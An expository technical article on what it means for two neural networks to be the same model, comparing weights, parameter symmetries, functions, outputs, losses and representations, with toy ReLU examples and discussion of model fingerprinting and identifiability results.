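# When Are Two Neural Networks the Same Model? Comparing Weights, Loss, Outputs and Representations

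## Four ways to call two networks the same

An artificial neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, which are set by training. Two trained networks can count as the same model because their numbers match, they score equally well, they give the same outputs, or they pass through the same internal states on the way to those outputs. Which criterion matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. An engineer who has shrunk a model wants to know whether its users will notice. *Black Boxes, White Noise* (Farmahinifarahani and Lopes, 2023) describes the investigator of a stolen model, whose thief may have altered the file without changing what the model does. A theorist of training may want to know how much one can change a trained network before it becomes a different one. The four criteria can lead to different answers about the same pair of networks.

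### Terms and two small examples

A network's parameters, or weights, are its adjustable numbers. Together with the architecture, meaning the units and the wiring between them, they determine a function from inputs to outputs. Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation*, call the parameters a "parametrization" and the function its "realization", and distinguish them because many parametrizations can share one realization. Below, θ stands for the list of parameters and f(x; θ) for the output on input x.

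The loss measures how far a network's outputs are from the target answers, on average over a dataset. The dataset is a finite sample from an input distribution, which specifies how often each kind of input occurs. The loss depends on this distribution, as does any comparison of outputs that averages over inputs, but the network's function does not.

The examples throughout use two toy networks, both with the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The one-unit network computes f(x) = a·ReLU(wx), with w positive. Its output is awx for positive x and 0 for negative x, so the function depends on the two weights only through their product aw. The weight pairs (a, w) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are 9.04 apart but compute the same function, while (1, 1) and (1.1, 1.1) are only 0.14 apart but give outputs that differ by 21% for positive x.

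The two-unit network has incoming weights of 1 and −1, and both outgoing weights are 1, so it computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the absolute value of x. The first unit responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones.

### The exact notions form a chain

If "same" means exactly equal, most of the candidate definitions line up from the strictest to the loosest:

1. Same weights: θ = θ′.
2. Same weights up to symmetry: some function-preserving symmetry of the architecture, such as a reordering of its hidden units, turns θ into θ′.
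3. Same function: f(x; θ) = f(x; θ′) for every possible input x.
4. Same outputs on the data: f(x; θ) = f(x; θ′) for every x in the dataset.
5. Same loss: θ and θ′ have equal loss on that dataset.

Each line implies the next. The last implication holds because the loss depends on a network only through its outputs. It would fail for a training objective that also penalizes large weights, since the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function but different penalties.

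The converse of each implication is false. For example, the networks (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have different weights but are equal up to symmetry, because multiplying w by a positive number and dividing a by the same number is a symmetry of ReLU networks.

Two networks can compute the same function even if no symmetry turns one into the other. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, proved that reordering and positive rescaling are the only sufficiently regular maps of the whole parameter space that preserve a ReLU network's function. Particular networks can still have other redundancies. In the two-unit architecture with both incoming weights equal to 1, outgoing weights of 1 and 1 give 2·ReLU(x), and so do 0.5 and 1.5. Rescaling a unit doesn't change the product of its incoming and outgoing weights, and reordering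 only swaps the products, so these symmetries can't turn the first network into the second. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, call these remaining redundancies "hidden symmetries", and their experiments suggest that they become more likely as networks grow deeper.

Two networks with equal outputs on a dataset do not necessarily compute the same function either. ReLU(x) and |x| agree on every positive input, but at x = −1 ReLU gives 0 and the absolute value gives 1. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, created a similar case with a two-layer ReLU network for recognizing handwritten digits. They changed its first-layer weights only along input directions that never occur in the training data, so its outputs on that data stayed the same. When they added noise to the inputs, the changed network had a higher error than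 the original.

Two networks can have the same loss but different outputs. Suppose the dataset holds a single example, x = 1 with target 1.5, and the loss is the squared error. The weights (1, 1) give an output of 1 and the weights (2, 1) give an output of 2. Both outputs miss the target by 0.5, so both networks have a loss of 0.25. The exception is a squared error of zero, where every output equals its target, so two networks that both reach it must give the same outputs on that dataset.

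Outside that exception, two models with equal scores can still disagree on many individual answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that compressed language models nearly as accurate as their originals had "flipped" many answers, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) made 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its baseline on some task. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

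Accuracy is a coarser score than loss, so these figures are only indirect evidence about the last link of the chain. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) give more direct evidence in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They compared the predictions of small language models that differed only in their random training seed, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Between roughly step 256 and step 2,000 of training, the models' predictions grew less alike while each model's loss kept falling.

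### Representations stand outside the chain

A representation is the set of activations in a network's layer for a given set of inputs. Equal weights give equal representations, but equal outputs neither imply nor follow from equal representations, so representations have no fixed place in the list relative to outputs. In the one-unit network, the hidden activation is ReLU(wx), which depends only on w. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) therefore give the same function, though their activations differ tenfold. The weights (1, 1) and (2, 1) give the same activations, but their outputs differ twofold.

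Braun and colleagues proved that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with different representations, and different functions with the same representations. They demonstrated the first case in the digit network by adjusting its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted label of every training image stayed the same.

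Outputs and representations are not fully independent. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, point out that if two networks clearly differ in their outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) contains a result in the other direction. Under certain nondegeneracy assumptions, models with equivalent behavior have final-layer representations related by an invertible affine map (a linear map plus a shift). This result depends heavily on those assumptions. Among their linear networks, Braun and colleagues found pairs that computed the same function, but a linear map predicted one hidden layer poorly from the other because one of the two also carried input directions irrelevant to the task.

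The table compares three settings of the one-unit network with the reference (1, 1), using the single training example from above (x = 1, target 1.5). The set of settings that match the reference is different in each column.

| Weights (a, w) | Distance from (1, 1) | Loss (reference: 0.25) | Output for positive x | Hidden activation for positive x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0.1) | 9.04 | 0.25 | the same | one tenth |
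| (1.1, 1.1) | 0.14 | 0.084 | 21% larger | 10% larger |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 0.25 | twice as large | the same |

### Equivalence and neighborhood

Separately trained networks rarely match exactly in any useful sense, so in practice people accept an approximate match, which changes the logic of the comparison.

*On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference between requiring two networks' outputs to be equal and requiring them to be close. Equality of outputs on all inputs is an equivalence relation: every network equals itself, the order of comparison does not matter, and if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. The last property, transitivity, allows us to sort all networks into separate classes. If outputs only have to differ by less than some tolerance ε on every input, the relation may not be transitive.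 For example, suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, the tolerance is 0.1, and three one-unit networks have products aw of 1, 1.08 and 1.16. The first and second networks are close, and so are the second and third, but the first and third differ by 0.16 at x = 1.

Stipulating that closeness is transitive does not fix this. A network with a product of 1 can be connected to one with a product of 1,000 through steps of 0.08, so every network along the way would count as the same.

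A tolerance defines a neighborhood, the set of parameters within that tolerance of a reference network by a stated measure of difference. Neighborhoods of different networks overlap, so they do not sort networks into kinds, and a claim that two models are the same has to specify the reference, the measure and the tolerance. People often leave these out. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none had declared a numerical margin in advance.

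The choice of measure can matter as much as the tolerance. Farmahinifarahani and Lopes judge similarity by the correlation between outputs and count a function and its double as very similar. By that standard (1, 1) and (2, 1) match perfectly, even though the difference between their outputs is large.

A loose criterion can also require exact equality of something coarser than the full output, rather than closeness. For example, Eleftheriadis and colleagues also consider classifiers that always choose the same top class. This relation is transitive because it requires exact equality. Choosing the same class doesn't imply having close outputs, or vice versa. If one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and another gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the outputs are close but the choices differ. If the second network instead gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the choices agree but the outputs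 are far apart.

### With tolerances, the chain comes apart

When equality is relaxed to closeness, the implications from weights to functions and from functions to losses hold only locally. For any one network and a bounded set of inputs, a small enough change in the weights keeps the change in output as small as one likes; Berner and colleagues note that the map from parameters to functions has this property everywhere. How small the change must be depends on the starting weights. At (1, 1), increasing w by 0.01 changes the output by 1%. At (100, 0.01), the same increase takes w from 0.01 to 0.02 and doubles the output. Both starting points compute the same function, so a safe tolerance on the weights can't be determined from the function alone.

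Closeness of functions does not guarantee closeness of weights either, even if we can choose the most favorable weights for one of the two functions. Berner and colleagues give an example with two inputs and a single unit. The unit has incoming weights (r, 0) and an outgoing weight of 0, so its output is always zero. A second function responds only to the second input, with a slope of 1/k, so it gets arbitrarily close to the first function as k grows. But any weights that make the unit compute the second function must include a first incoming weight of 0. They are therefore at least r away from the original weights, and r can be any positive number.

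Two models can also have similar outputs but very different losses. Language models are usually trained on cross-entropy, which for each example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the right answer. If one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.000001, the probabilities differ by less than 0.001, but the losses are 6.9 and 13.8.

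Statisticians draw the same distinctions in far simpler models. *Logistic Regression Equivalence* (2023) offers separate tests for whether two regression models have equivalent coefficients, individual predictions or average accuracy. Two models that fail one test may still pass a weaker one. The case for separate tests is stronger for neural networks, because many different weight settings can produce the same function.

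In the one-unit network, the resulting neighborhoods of (1, 1) have different shapes. The weights within a distance of 0.1 form a small disc. The weights whose output stays within 10% of the reference form an unbounded band along the curve aw = 1. The weights whose hidden activation stays within 10% form a straight strip, with w between 0.9 and 1.1 and any value of a.

### Where the criteria part

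Several questions about trained networks depend on which of these regions we mean, though they don't sound like questions of definition. One is which inputs count. ReLU(x) and |x| are equal on positive inputs but differ on negative ones, so if a dataset contains only positive inputs, whether they are the same model depends on whether we count inputs outside the dataset.

Researchers call a minimum flat if the loss rises slowly as the parameters move away from it. But flatness can differ even when the function is the same. The parameters (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) give the same function and the same loss, yet a step in w that barely changes the loss at one changes it greatly at the other. The size of a basin, the low-loss region around a trained network, also depends on whether we measure closeness in weights or outputs. In the one-unit example, the disc of nearby weights has an area of about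 0.03, while the band of weights that give nearby outputs has infinite area.

Other researchers ask whether a path of low loss connects two trained networks. Swapping the two units of the absolute-value network gives a second point in parameter space with the same function, so before looking for a path we have to decide whether the two points count as one solution or two. Interpretation also depends on which definition of sameness we use. An explanation of what a hidden unit does describes a representation, and another network with identical outputs may have no such unit.

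## Same weights, up to the symmetries of the architecture

Equality of weights is the strictest criterion. Two networks with the same architecture and weights give the same output on every input, which no set of tests can guarantee.

Two networks with equal weights will also respond in the same way to the same further training, which having the same function does not guarantee. A training step changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that language models with the same function can have different gradients. In the one-unit network, a small training step changes the output by an amount proportional to a² + w². This is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), so the same step on the same example moves the second network's output about fifty times as far.

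### Weights as evidence of origin

Weights also carry traces of where a model came from. Training starts from random numbers, and fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, usually leaves much of its starting point in place. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses these traces to test whether two language models began from independent random weights. Under the paper's definition, two models with independent starting weights count as independent even if they were trained on the same data or one was trained to imitate the other's outputs.

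It is hard to know how similar the weights of unrelated models would look by chance, because retraining a large language model thousands of times to find out would be too expensive. Zhu and colleagues avoided the retraining by using a symmetry. The usual ways of choosing starting weights treat all hidden units in a layer alike, and so do the usual training algorithms. Reordering the units before training would therefore give the same trained model with its units reordered. This makes a copy of a trained model with its hidden units shuffled as likely an outcome of training as the model itself.

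The test shuffles the order of one model's units many times and counts how often a shuffled copy resembles the other model more than the original does. If the models are unrelated, the original's rank among the copies is random. If one model descends from the other, the 17th unit in one still resembles the 17th unit in the other, and shuffling destroys this resemblance. With 99 copies, the smallest possible p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are unrelated) is 0.01. A faster version matches each unit to its most similar counterpart and checks whether the matching follows the original order.

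Zhu and colleagues applied these tests to 21 public models with the architecture of Meta's Llama-7B, which form 69 related and 141 independent pairs. For every related pair, the faster version gave a p-value at the numerical floor of about 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. One of the related models had been fine-tuned on 750 billion further tokens (words or pieces of words). They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, derives from Llama 2. To check for false alarms, they trained two models on the same data from different random weights. At four points in training, the p-values ranged from 0.06 to 0.93, as expected for independent models.

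Outputs were a poor guide to ancestry in the same experiments. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but its next-token predictions were further from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, found a similar problem with a fingerprint built from the words that a model's late hidden states point to. The fingerprints of independently trained models that had seen identical data overlapped by 0.48, while those of models fine-tuned from a shared base overlapped by 0.39. Such a fingerprint seems to reflect shared training data at least as strongly as shared ancestry.

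A thief can defeat the exact test by shuffling the hidden units after copying a model. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test, which uses the two sets of incoming weights, "gate" and "up", that each hidden unit has in these models. It matches the units of two models once by their gate activations and once by their up activations, then checks whether the two matchings agree. Its output is not a guaranteed p-value, but it behaved like one on the 141 independent pairs and stayed at its minimum for all related pairs. The test still detected the relationship after the researchers retrained single feed-forward layers from scratch. They concede that nobody can list every change of weights that preserves a large model's outputs, so they can't show that the test withstands all of them.

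### Why raw distance fails

The simplest way to compare two networks' weights is to compute the Euclidean distance between them. This distance is a poor measure of how much the networks' functions differ. In the absolute-value network, swapping the two units moves the weights by 2.83 but leaves the output unchanged for every input. Setting both outgoing weights to zero moves the weights by only 1.41, but the network then outputs zero everywhere.

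The same problem occurs with real models. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which related language models were sometimes further apart than unrelated ones. When they used the same distance in their shuffling test, every related pair got the lowest possible p-value. They hypothesize that comparison with shuffled copies puts the distances on a common scale.

### The symmetries and their formulas

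*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the changes to a network's weights that preserve the function it computes. Many of them occur in a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are bias vectors, and σ is the activation function.

Reordering (permuting) the hidden units leaves the network's outputs unchanged for any σ that treats all units alike. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings. Positive rescaling also preserves the outputs for ReLU units, as in the one-unit network, because ReLU(λz) = λReLU(z) for positive λ. The activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve through zero, doesn't allow this rescaling. But tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so one can flip the signs of a unit's bias and all the weights into and out of it without changing the outputs.

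Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have further symmetries. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. Its layers read these lists, compute something and add the result back, and the running total is the residual stream. The layers are of two kinds. Feed-forward layers resemble the network above, and attention layers move information between tokens. An attention layer contains several heads, and each head computes

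softmax(XW_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √d) · XW_V W_O,

where each row of X represents a token, d is the head's dimension, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The four matrices produce the head's queries, keys, values and output. They matter only through the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O, so any invertible matrix placed inside a product, together with its inverse, cancels out.

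| Symmetry | Where it occurs | Change of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Hidden units with the same activation function | W₁ → PW₁, b₁ → Pb₁, W₂ → W₂Pᵀ, with P a permutation matrix |
| Positive rescaling | ReLU units | W₁ → DW₁, b₁ → Db₁, W₂ → W₂D⁻¹, with D diagonal and positive |
| Sign change | tanh units | The same, with entries of D equal to 1 or −1 |
| Invertible map, query-key | Attention heads | W_Q → W_Q M, W_K → W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ |
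| Invertible map, value-output | Attention heads | W_V → W_V N, W_O → N⁻¹W_O |
| Rotation | Residual stream | Matrices that write to the stream: W → WQ; matrices that read from it: W → QᵀW |

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, sort these symmetries into four classes: permutations, "semi-permutations", orthogonal maps (rotations and reflections) and invertible maps. Semi-permutations can split units as well as reorder them. Since ReLU(z) = ReLU(αz) + ReLU((1 − α)z) for α between 0 and 1, two units can replace one if the network has room for another. Attention heads can be split in a similar way, and their order doesn't matter because the layer adds up their outputs. The four classes aren't quite nested, although the paper presents them that way. An even split turns a vector of length 1 into one of length 0.71, whereas orthogonal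 maps preserve length.

Details of the architecture can remove some of this freedom. Many language models encode word order with rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on a token's position. This puts a rotation between W_Q and W_Kᵀ, so M cancels only if it commutes with every such rotation. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that M can then only rotate and scale separate pairs of coordinates. In a head of dimension 64, this cuts the number of free parameters in M from 4,096 to 64. Rotary embedding does not restrict the value-output maps. Modern feed-forward layers also have less freedom. *Same Function, Different Gradients* describes how, in the common SwiGLU design, one can scale a unit's up weights and divide its outgoing weights by the same factor, but the gate weights must stay fixed.

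Whether the residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's outputs depends on how the model normalizes the stream before each layer. RMSNorm divides each token's vector by its root-mean-square size, which rotation doesn't change. *ARO* (2026) stresses that the input embeddings, all the layers and the output head must share one rotation matrix Q. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which would break the symmetry, so *QuaRot* (2024) first moves these scales into the neighboring weight matrices. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. According to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so an arbitrary rotation changes the result. A LayerNorm model has the full rotation symmetry only after it is rewritten in RMSNorm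 form.

Someone who wants to disguise a stolen model can make any of these changes. Tang, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, warn that fingerprints based on parameters can be sensitive to transformations of the model, while those based on representations may match unrelated models. One response is to use quantities that the symmetries don't affect. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the singular values of the gate matrices, which measure how strongly each matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Neither reordering the hidden units nor rotating the residual stream changes these values. However, moving the RMSNorm scales into the gate matrix can change them without changing the model's function.

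### The quotient space and alignment

The quotient space treats each orbit, meaning all the weight settings related by a chosen set of symmetries, as a single point. In the one-unit network with positive weights, the orbits under rescaling are the curves on which aw is constant, so the value of aw identifies each point of the quotient. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) shows that, away from degenerate settings, the quotient of a shallow network's parameter space by permutation and rescaling is a smooth space, on which calculus works as usual.

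To compare two networks in the quotient, one can fix the first network's weights θ and search the orbit of the second network's weights θ′ for the point closest to θ. This search is called alignment, and the resulting distance is the minimum of ‖θ − gθ′‖ over all symmetries g. *Tensor Algebra Toolkit for Folded Mixture Models* (2025), which studies statistical models with similar redundancies, proved that this minimum is a proper distance when there are finitely many symmetries and they preserve Euclidean distance. Permutations and sign changes meet both conditions.

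The definition fails for rescaling, which does not preserve distance. Suppose we want the distance between the one-unit functions with aw = 1 and aw = 2. From (1, 1), the closest setting with a product of 2 is (1.41, 1.41), which is 0.59 away. From (10, 0.1), which computes the same function as (1, 1), the closest is only about 0.1 away. Further along the curves the gap shrinks towards zero, although one function is still twice the other. One remedy is to choose a fixed representative of each orbit before measuring, such as the one with a = w.

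Alignment can also be hard to compute. For a single hidden layer, finding the best permutation is a linear assignment problem, which means pairing the items in two lists so that the total mismatch is smallest, and fast algorithms can solve it. With several layers, the best order in one depends on the order in the next. Theus and colleagues describe their matching objective as NP-hard and approximate the solution by solving for one layer at a time. For the residual stream, they have an exact formula for the rotation that brings two sets of weights closest together. Both Theus and colleagues and Tran and colleagues match attention heads by comparing the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O, which the invertible maps leave unchanged. Tran and colleagues then search for the best M and N for each matched pair.

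Researchers usually align separately trained networks to find low-loss straight lines between them. Alignment is less reliable for judging whether two networks are the same, because the search is approximate. A large distance after alignment may mean that the networks differ, or that the search missed the right symmetry. Tran and colleagues note that there is generally no principled way to certify that an alignment is the best one.

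### When symmetries account for every equal function

If no symmetry of the architecture relates two networks' weights, the networks may still compute the same function, unless a theorem rules out other redundancies. Zhao and colleagues call a group of symmetries complete if any two weight settings that compute the same function are related by one of its members.

Sussmann's classic 1992 theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, f(x) = d + Σ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ). If two irreducible networks of this kind compute the same function, reordering the hidden units and changing signs turns one into the other. As Farrugia-Roberts (2023) explains in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, a network is reducible if some unit has an outgoing weight of zero or an incoming weight of zero, or if two units have the same incoming weight and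 bias, or exactly opposite ones. In each case, a smaller network could compute the same function.

Reducible settings have zero volume in parameter space, so random weights are almost never reducible. Farrugia-Roberts argues that these settings may still matter, because training does not choose weights at random and could favor simple solutions. The paper gives an algorithm that reduces any tanh network of this kind to a standard form. The algorithm merges or zeroes out redundant units, flips signs until the remaining incoming weights are positive, and sorts the units. Two networks compute the same function exactly when their standard forms are equal.

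Running these steps in reverse produces every weight setting with a given function. These settings are isolated points if the network is irreducible, but form a single connected set if it is reducible. They are connected because a blank unit can gradually take over the role of another unit, whose place is then free for a third. Units can therefore trade places without changing the function. If half of the units are redundant, a path of at most seven straight segments connects any two of the settings.

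Sussmann's theorem requires exact equality, which limits its use for trained networks. For example, a network with two tanh units that have incoming weights of 1 and 1.001 and no biases is irreducible, because the units aren't duplicates. But with outgoing weights of 1 and 1, its outputs differ by less than 0.005 on every input from those with outgoing weights of 11 and −9. Even after the best reordering and sign changes, the two weight settings are 13 apart.

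ReLU networks are more complicated. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) proves that if two deep ReLU networks have the same architecture, give the same outputs on a region of inputs, and both meet four conditions, then their weights are equal up to permutation and positive rescaling. The first condition is that the weight matrix of each hidden layer has full row rank, so no hidden layer can be wider than the layer before it. The other three concern the boundaries where ReLU units switch on or off, because the function bends there and the weights can be recovered from those bends. Each unit's boundary must cross the region, the bend it causes must show in the output, and bends from later layers must not be mistaken for the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer.

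The paper gives a small example of why width matters. A network has two inputs and three hidden units, with incoming weights (0, 2), (1, −1) and (−1, −1) and outgoing weights of 1. Reversing the signs of all the incoming weights changes the output by the sum of the three units' weighted inputs. That sum is always zero here, so the function stays the same, but neither reordering the units nor rescaling them by positive factors can produce the reversed weights. The width condition excludes the feed-forward layers of a typical transformer, which are wider than their input. The theorem also requires the networks to agree on a region of inputs with nonzero volume, so agreement on a finite dataset is not enough.

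Grillo and Montúfar partly removed the restriction on width in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026). For any architecture whose input and hidden layers all have at least two units, they found an open region of weight settings with no redundancy beyond permutation and rescaling. They also constructed open regions where extra continuous redundancy remains even though no unit is superfluous. A ReLU network with random weights can therefore easily be an exception, whereas the exceptions among tanh networks have zero volume.

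Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, determined exactly which networks are exceptions in one family. These networks have two hidden layers, the first of which is no wider than the input (a "bottleneck"), and generic weights, meaning weights without accidental alignments. Whether such a network has extra redundancy depends only on the signs of the weights and biases in its second hidden layer:

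- A unit whose incoming weights and bias are all negative never switches on, because the first layer's outputs are never negative. Its outgoing weights can then take any value.
- A unit whose incoming weights and bias are all positive never switches off. It acts as a linear function, which the network can produce in many ways.
- If every second-layer unit has a positive weight from the same first-layer unit, and its other weights and its bias are negative, the second layer's biases can cancel a shift in that first-layer unit's bias. In the simplest case, ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1) and ReLU(ReLU(x + 0.5) − 1.5) both equal ReLU(x − 1).

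Gegenfurtner and colleagues also give bounds on how common the exceptions are. With ten units in each hidden layer, between 99.0% and 99.5% of weight settings have no extra redundancy. With ten units in the first layer and 1,000 in the second, the share is at most 61%. The calculation treats every pattern of signs as equally likely, but training may well favor some patterns.

The same analysis gives a test of whether two networks in this family compute the same function, and the test runs in time polynomial in the size of the networks. It compares their first-layer boundaries, then checks whether one of the known redundancies explains any remaining difference. If the first layer can be wider than the input, or the weights need not be generic, deciding whether two networks compute the same function is coNP-hard, so no polynomial-time test exists unless P = NP.

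You cannot rule out extra redundancy in a deeper network by checking it piece by piece. Gegenfurtner and colleagues constructed a network with three hidden layers that has extra redundancy as a whole, even though no pair of neighboring layers has any on its own. The first two hidden layers only produce outputs for which the third layer's units never switch off, so those units act as a linear map.

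*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) identified a complete set of symmetries for deep ReLU networks, including some that span at least three layers. But having the complete set doesn't provide a quick way to find the symmetries that connect two given networks, and the hardness result makes it unlikely that any method can do so quickly in every case.

For attention, Tran and colleagues give conditions under which two sets of weights compute the same function only if reordering heads and applying the permitted invertible maps can turn one set into the other. With rotary embedding, the main conditions are that all the weight matrices have full rank and that no two heads compute attention scores in the same way. Random weights almost surely satisfy these conditions. But the theorem covers only one attention layer, and they know of no complete description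 of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model. So if two trained language models have the same weights up to the known symmetries, they compute the same function, but if they don't, they may still compute the same function.

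## Same loss: level sets and low-loss regions

Comparing losses is much easier than checking whether weights are equal up to symmetry, because it takes only one number per network and the networks don't need the same architecture. A principled argument for using loss is that the data affect training only through it.

The argument is clearest for Bayesian learning, which starts from a prior φ(θ), a probability distribution over the parameters, and revises it in the light of data. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the revised distribution, or posterior, after n examples as

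p(θ | data) = e^(−nL(θ)) φ(θ) / Z,

where L is the average negative log-likelihood, such as cross-entropy, and Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The parameters enter only through the prior and the loss. If two settings have the same prior density and the same loss, the data give no reason to prefer either, even if they compute different functions. A small gap in loss, on the other hand, matters a great deal. With 10,000 examples, a loss that is lower by 0.001 multiplies the posterior density by about 22,000.

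Ordinary training, unlike Bayesian inference, follows the slope of the loss. That slope can differ even between networks that compute the same function, as in the one-unit network.

### Level sets and two meanings of "basin"

A loss level set contains all parameters with the same loss on a given dataset. A sublevel set contains all parameters with loss at or below a given value. Suppose the one-unit network has a single training example, x = 1 with target 1, and the loss is ½(aw − 1)². The level set at zero is the curve aw = 1. The level set at 0.02 consists of two curves, aw = 0.8 and aw = 1.2, and the outputs on the second are 50% larger than on the first. The sublevel set at 0.02 is the band between these curves, including the curves.

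Researchers use "basin" for at least two kinds of region. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses it for the parameters near a minimum whose loss exceeds the minimum's by no more than a cutoff. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead divides parameter space into "basins of attraction", each containing all the starting points from which gradient descent, with very small steps, leads to a given minimum.

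A low-loss region and a basin of attraction can be very different. In the one-unit network, the point (a, w) = (−1, 2) has a loss of 4.5, so no low cutoff would include it. But gradient descent from there leads to about (0.55, 1.82), where the loss is zero, so the point is in the zero-loss curve's basin of attraction. The basin of the whole curve also differs from the basin of one point on it. Small gradient steps keep a² − w² constant, so only starting points with a = w lead to (1, 1), and the basin of that minimum is a line with no area.

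### The local learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure how quickly a low-loss region shrinks as the cutoff falls. They draw a ball around a minimum, small enough that no point inside has a lower loss. V(ε) is the volume of the part of the ball where the loss is less than ε above the minimum. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m − 1),

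where c is a positive constant and m is a positive integer, which is 1 in the simplest cases. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If m is 1, multiplying a small tolerance by 4 multiplies the volume by 4^λ. The definition uses the expected loss over the input distribution, not the loss on a finite sample. In the example here the two are the same if x = 1 is the only input that ever occurs.

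The low-loss region of the one-unit network is the band where aw differs from 1 by less than √(2ε). Near (1, 1), the product aw changes by about √2 for each unit of distance across the curve aw = 1, so the band is about 2√(2ε)/√2 = 2√ε wide. Inside a small ball of radius r, the band is about 2r long, so its area is about 4r√ε. The area grows as ε^(1/2), so the coefficient is 1/2.

By contrast, the loss ½(a − 1)² + ½(w − 1)² has an isolated minimum. Its low-loss region is a disc of radius √(2ε) and area 2πε, so the coefficient is 1. Reducing the tolerance ε a hundredfold shrinks the disc's area a hundredfold but the band's area only tenfold.

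If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, the coefficient is N/2, where N is the number of parameters. Directions in which the loss stays constant don't contribute, so Bushnaq and colleagues give the formula ½(N − N_free), where N_free is the number of parameters that can vary freely without affecting the loss. For the one-unit network this is ½(2 − 1) = ½.

The formula fails if the loss isn't locally a sum of quadratic terms. In an example from Lau and colleagues, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero on both axes, which cross at the origin. All second derivatives are zero there, so counting the curved directions gives 0, but the coefficient is 1/4.

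Lau and colleagues also proved that the coefficient stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables. Both (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) have a coefficient of 1/2, although the band around the first point is about seven times narrower. The coefficient therefore avoids the problem that rescaling causes for distances between weights.

In Bayesian learning, the coefficient λ affects how much posterior probability falls near a minimum. With n examples and loss L at the minimum, the negative logarithm of that probability is approximately nL + λ log n, plus a constant shared by all minima. With 10,000 examples and two minima of equal loss, the region around the one with λ = 1/2 gets about 100 times the probability of the region around the one with λ = 1, if we ignore constant factors.

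### Equal scores, different answers

Suppose two classifiers are each right on 90 of 100 items. They never disagree if they make the same ten mistakes with the same wrong answers, and they disagree on 20 items if their mistakes don't overlap. With three or more classes, any number in between is possible, because the classifiers can also give different wrong answers to the same item. If the mistakes were independent, we would expect one shared mistake and about 18 items that only one of the classifiers gets right.

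Dutta and colleagues measured this disagreement in compressed language models. On seven benchmarks, six compression schemes changed accuracy by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. The count of switched answers excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised it by 43% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

Dutta and colleagues attribute the close balance of gains and losses to the model's smaller margins on wrong answers. When Llama2-70b answered an MMLU question correctly, its most probable answer led the next by 0.76 in probability on average, compared with 0.43 when it was wrong. Small disturbances therefore change wrong answers more often. One form of 4-bit compression changed 13.2% of this model's wrong answers and 5.0% of its right ones. A changed wrong answer also had a better than one-in-three chance of becoming correct, because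 the three remaining options weren't equally likely.

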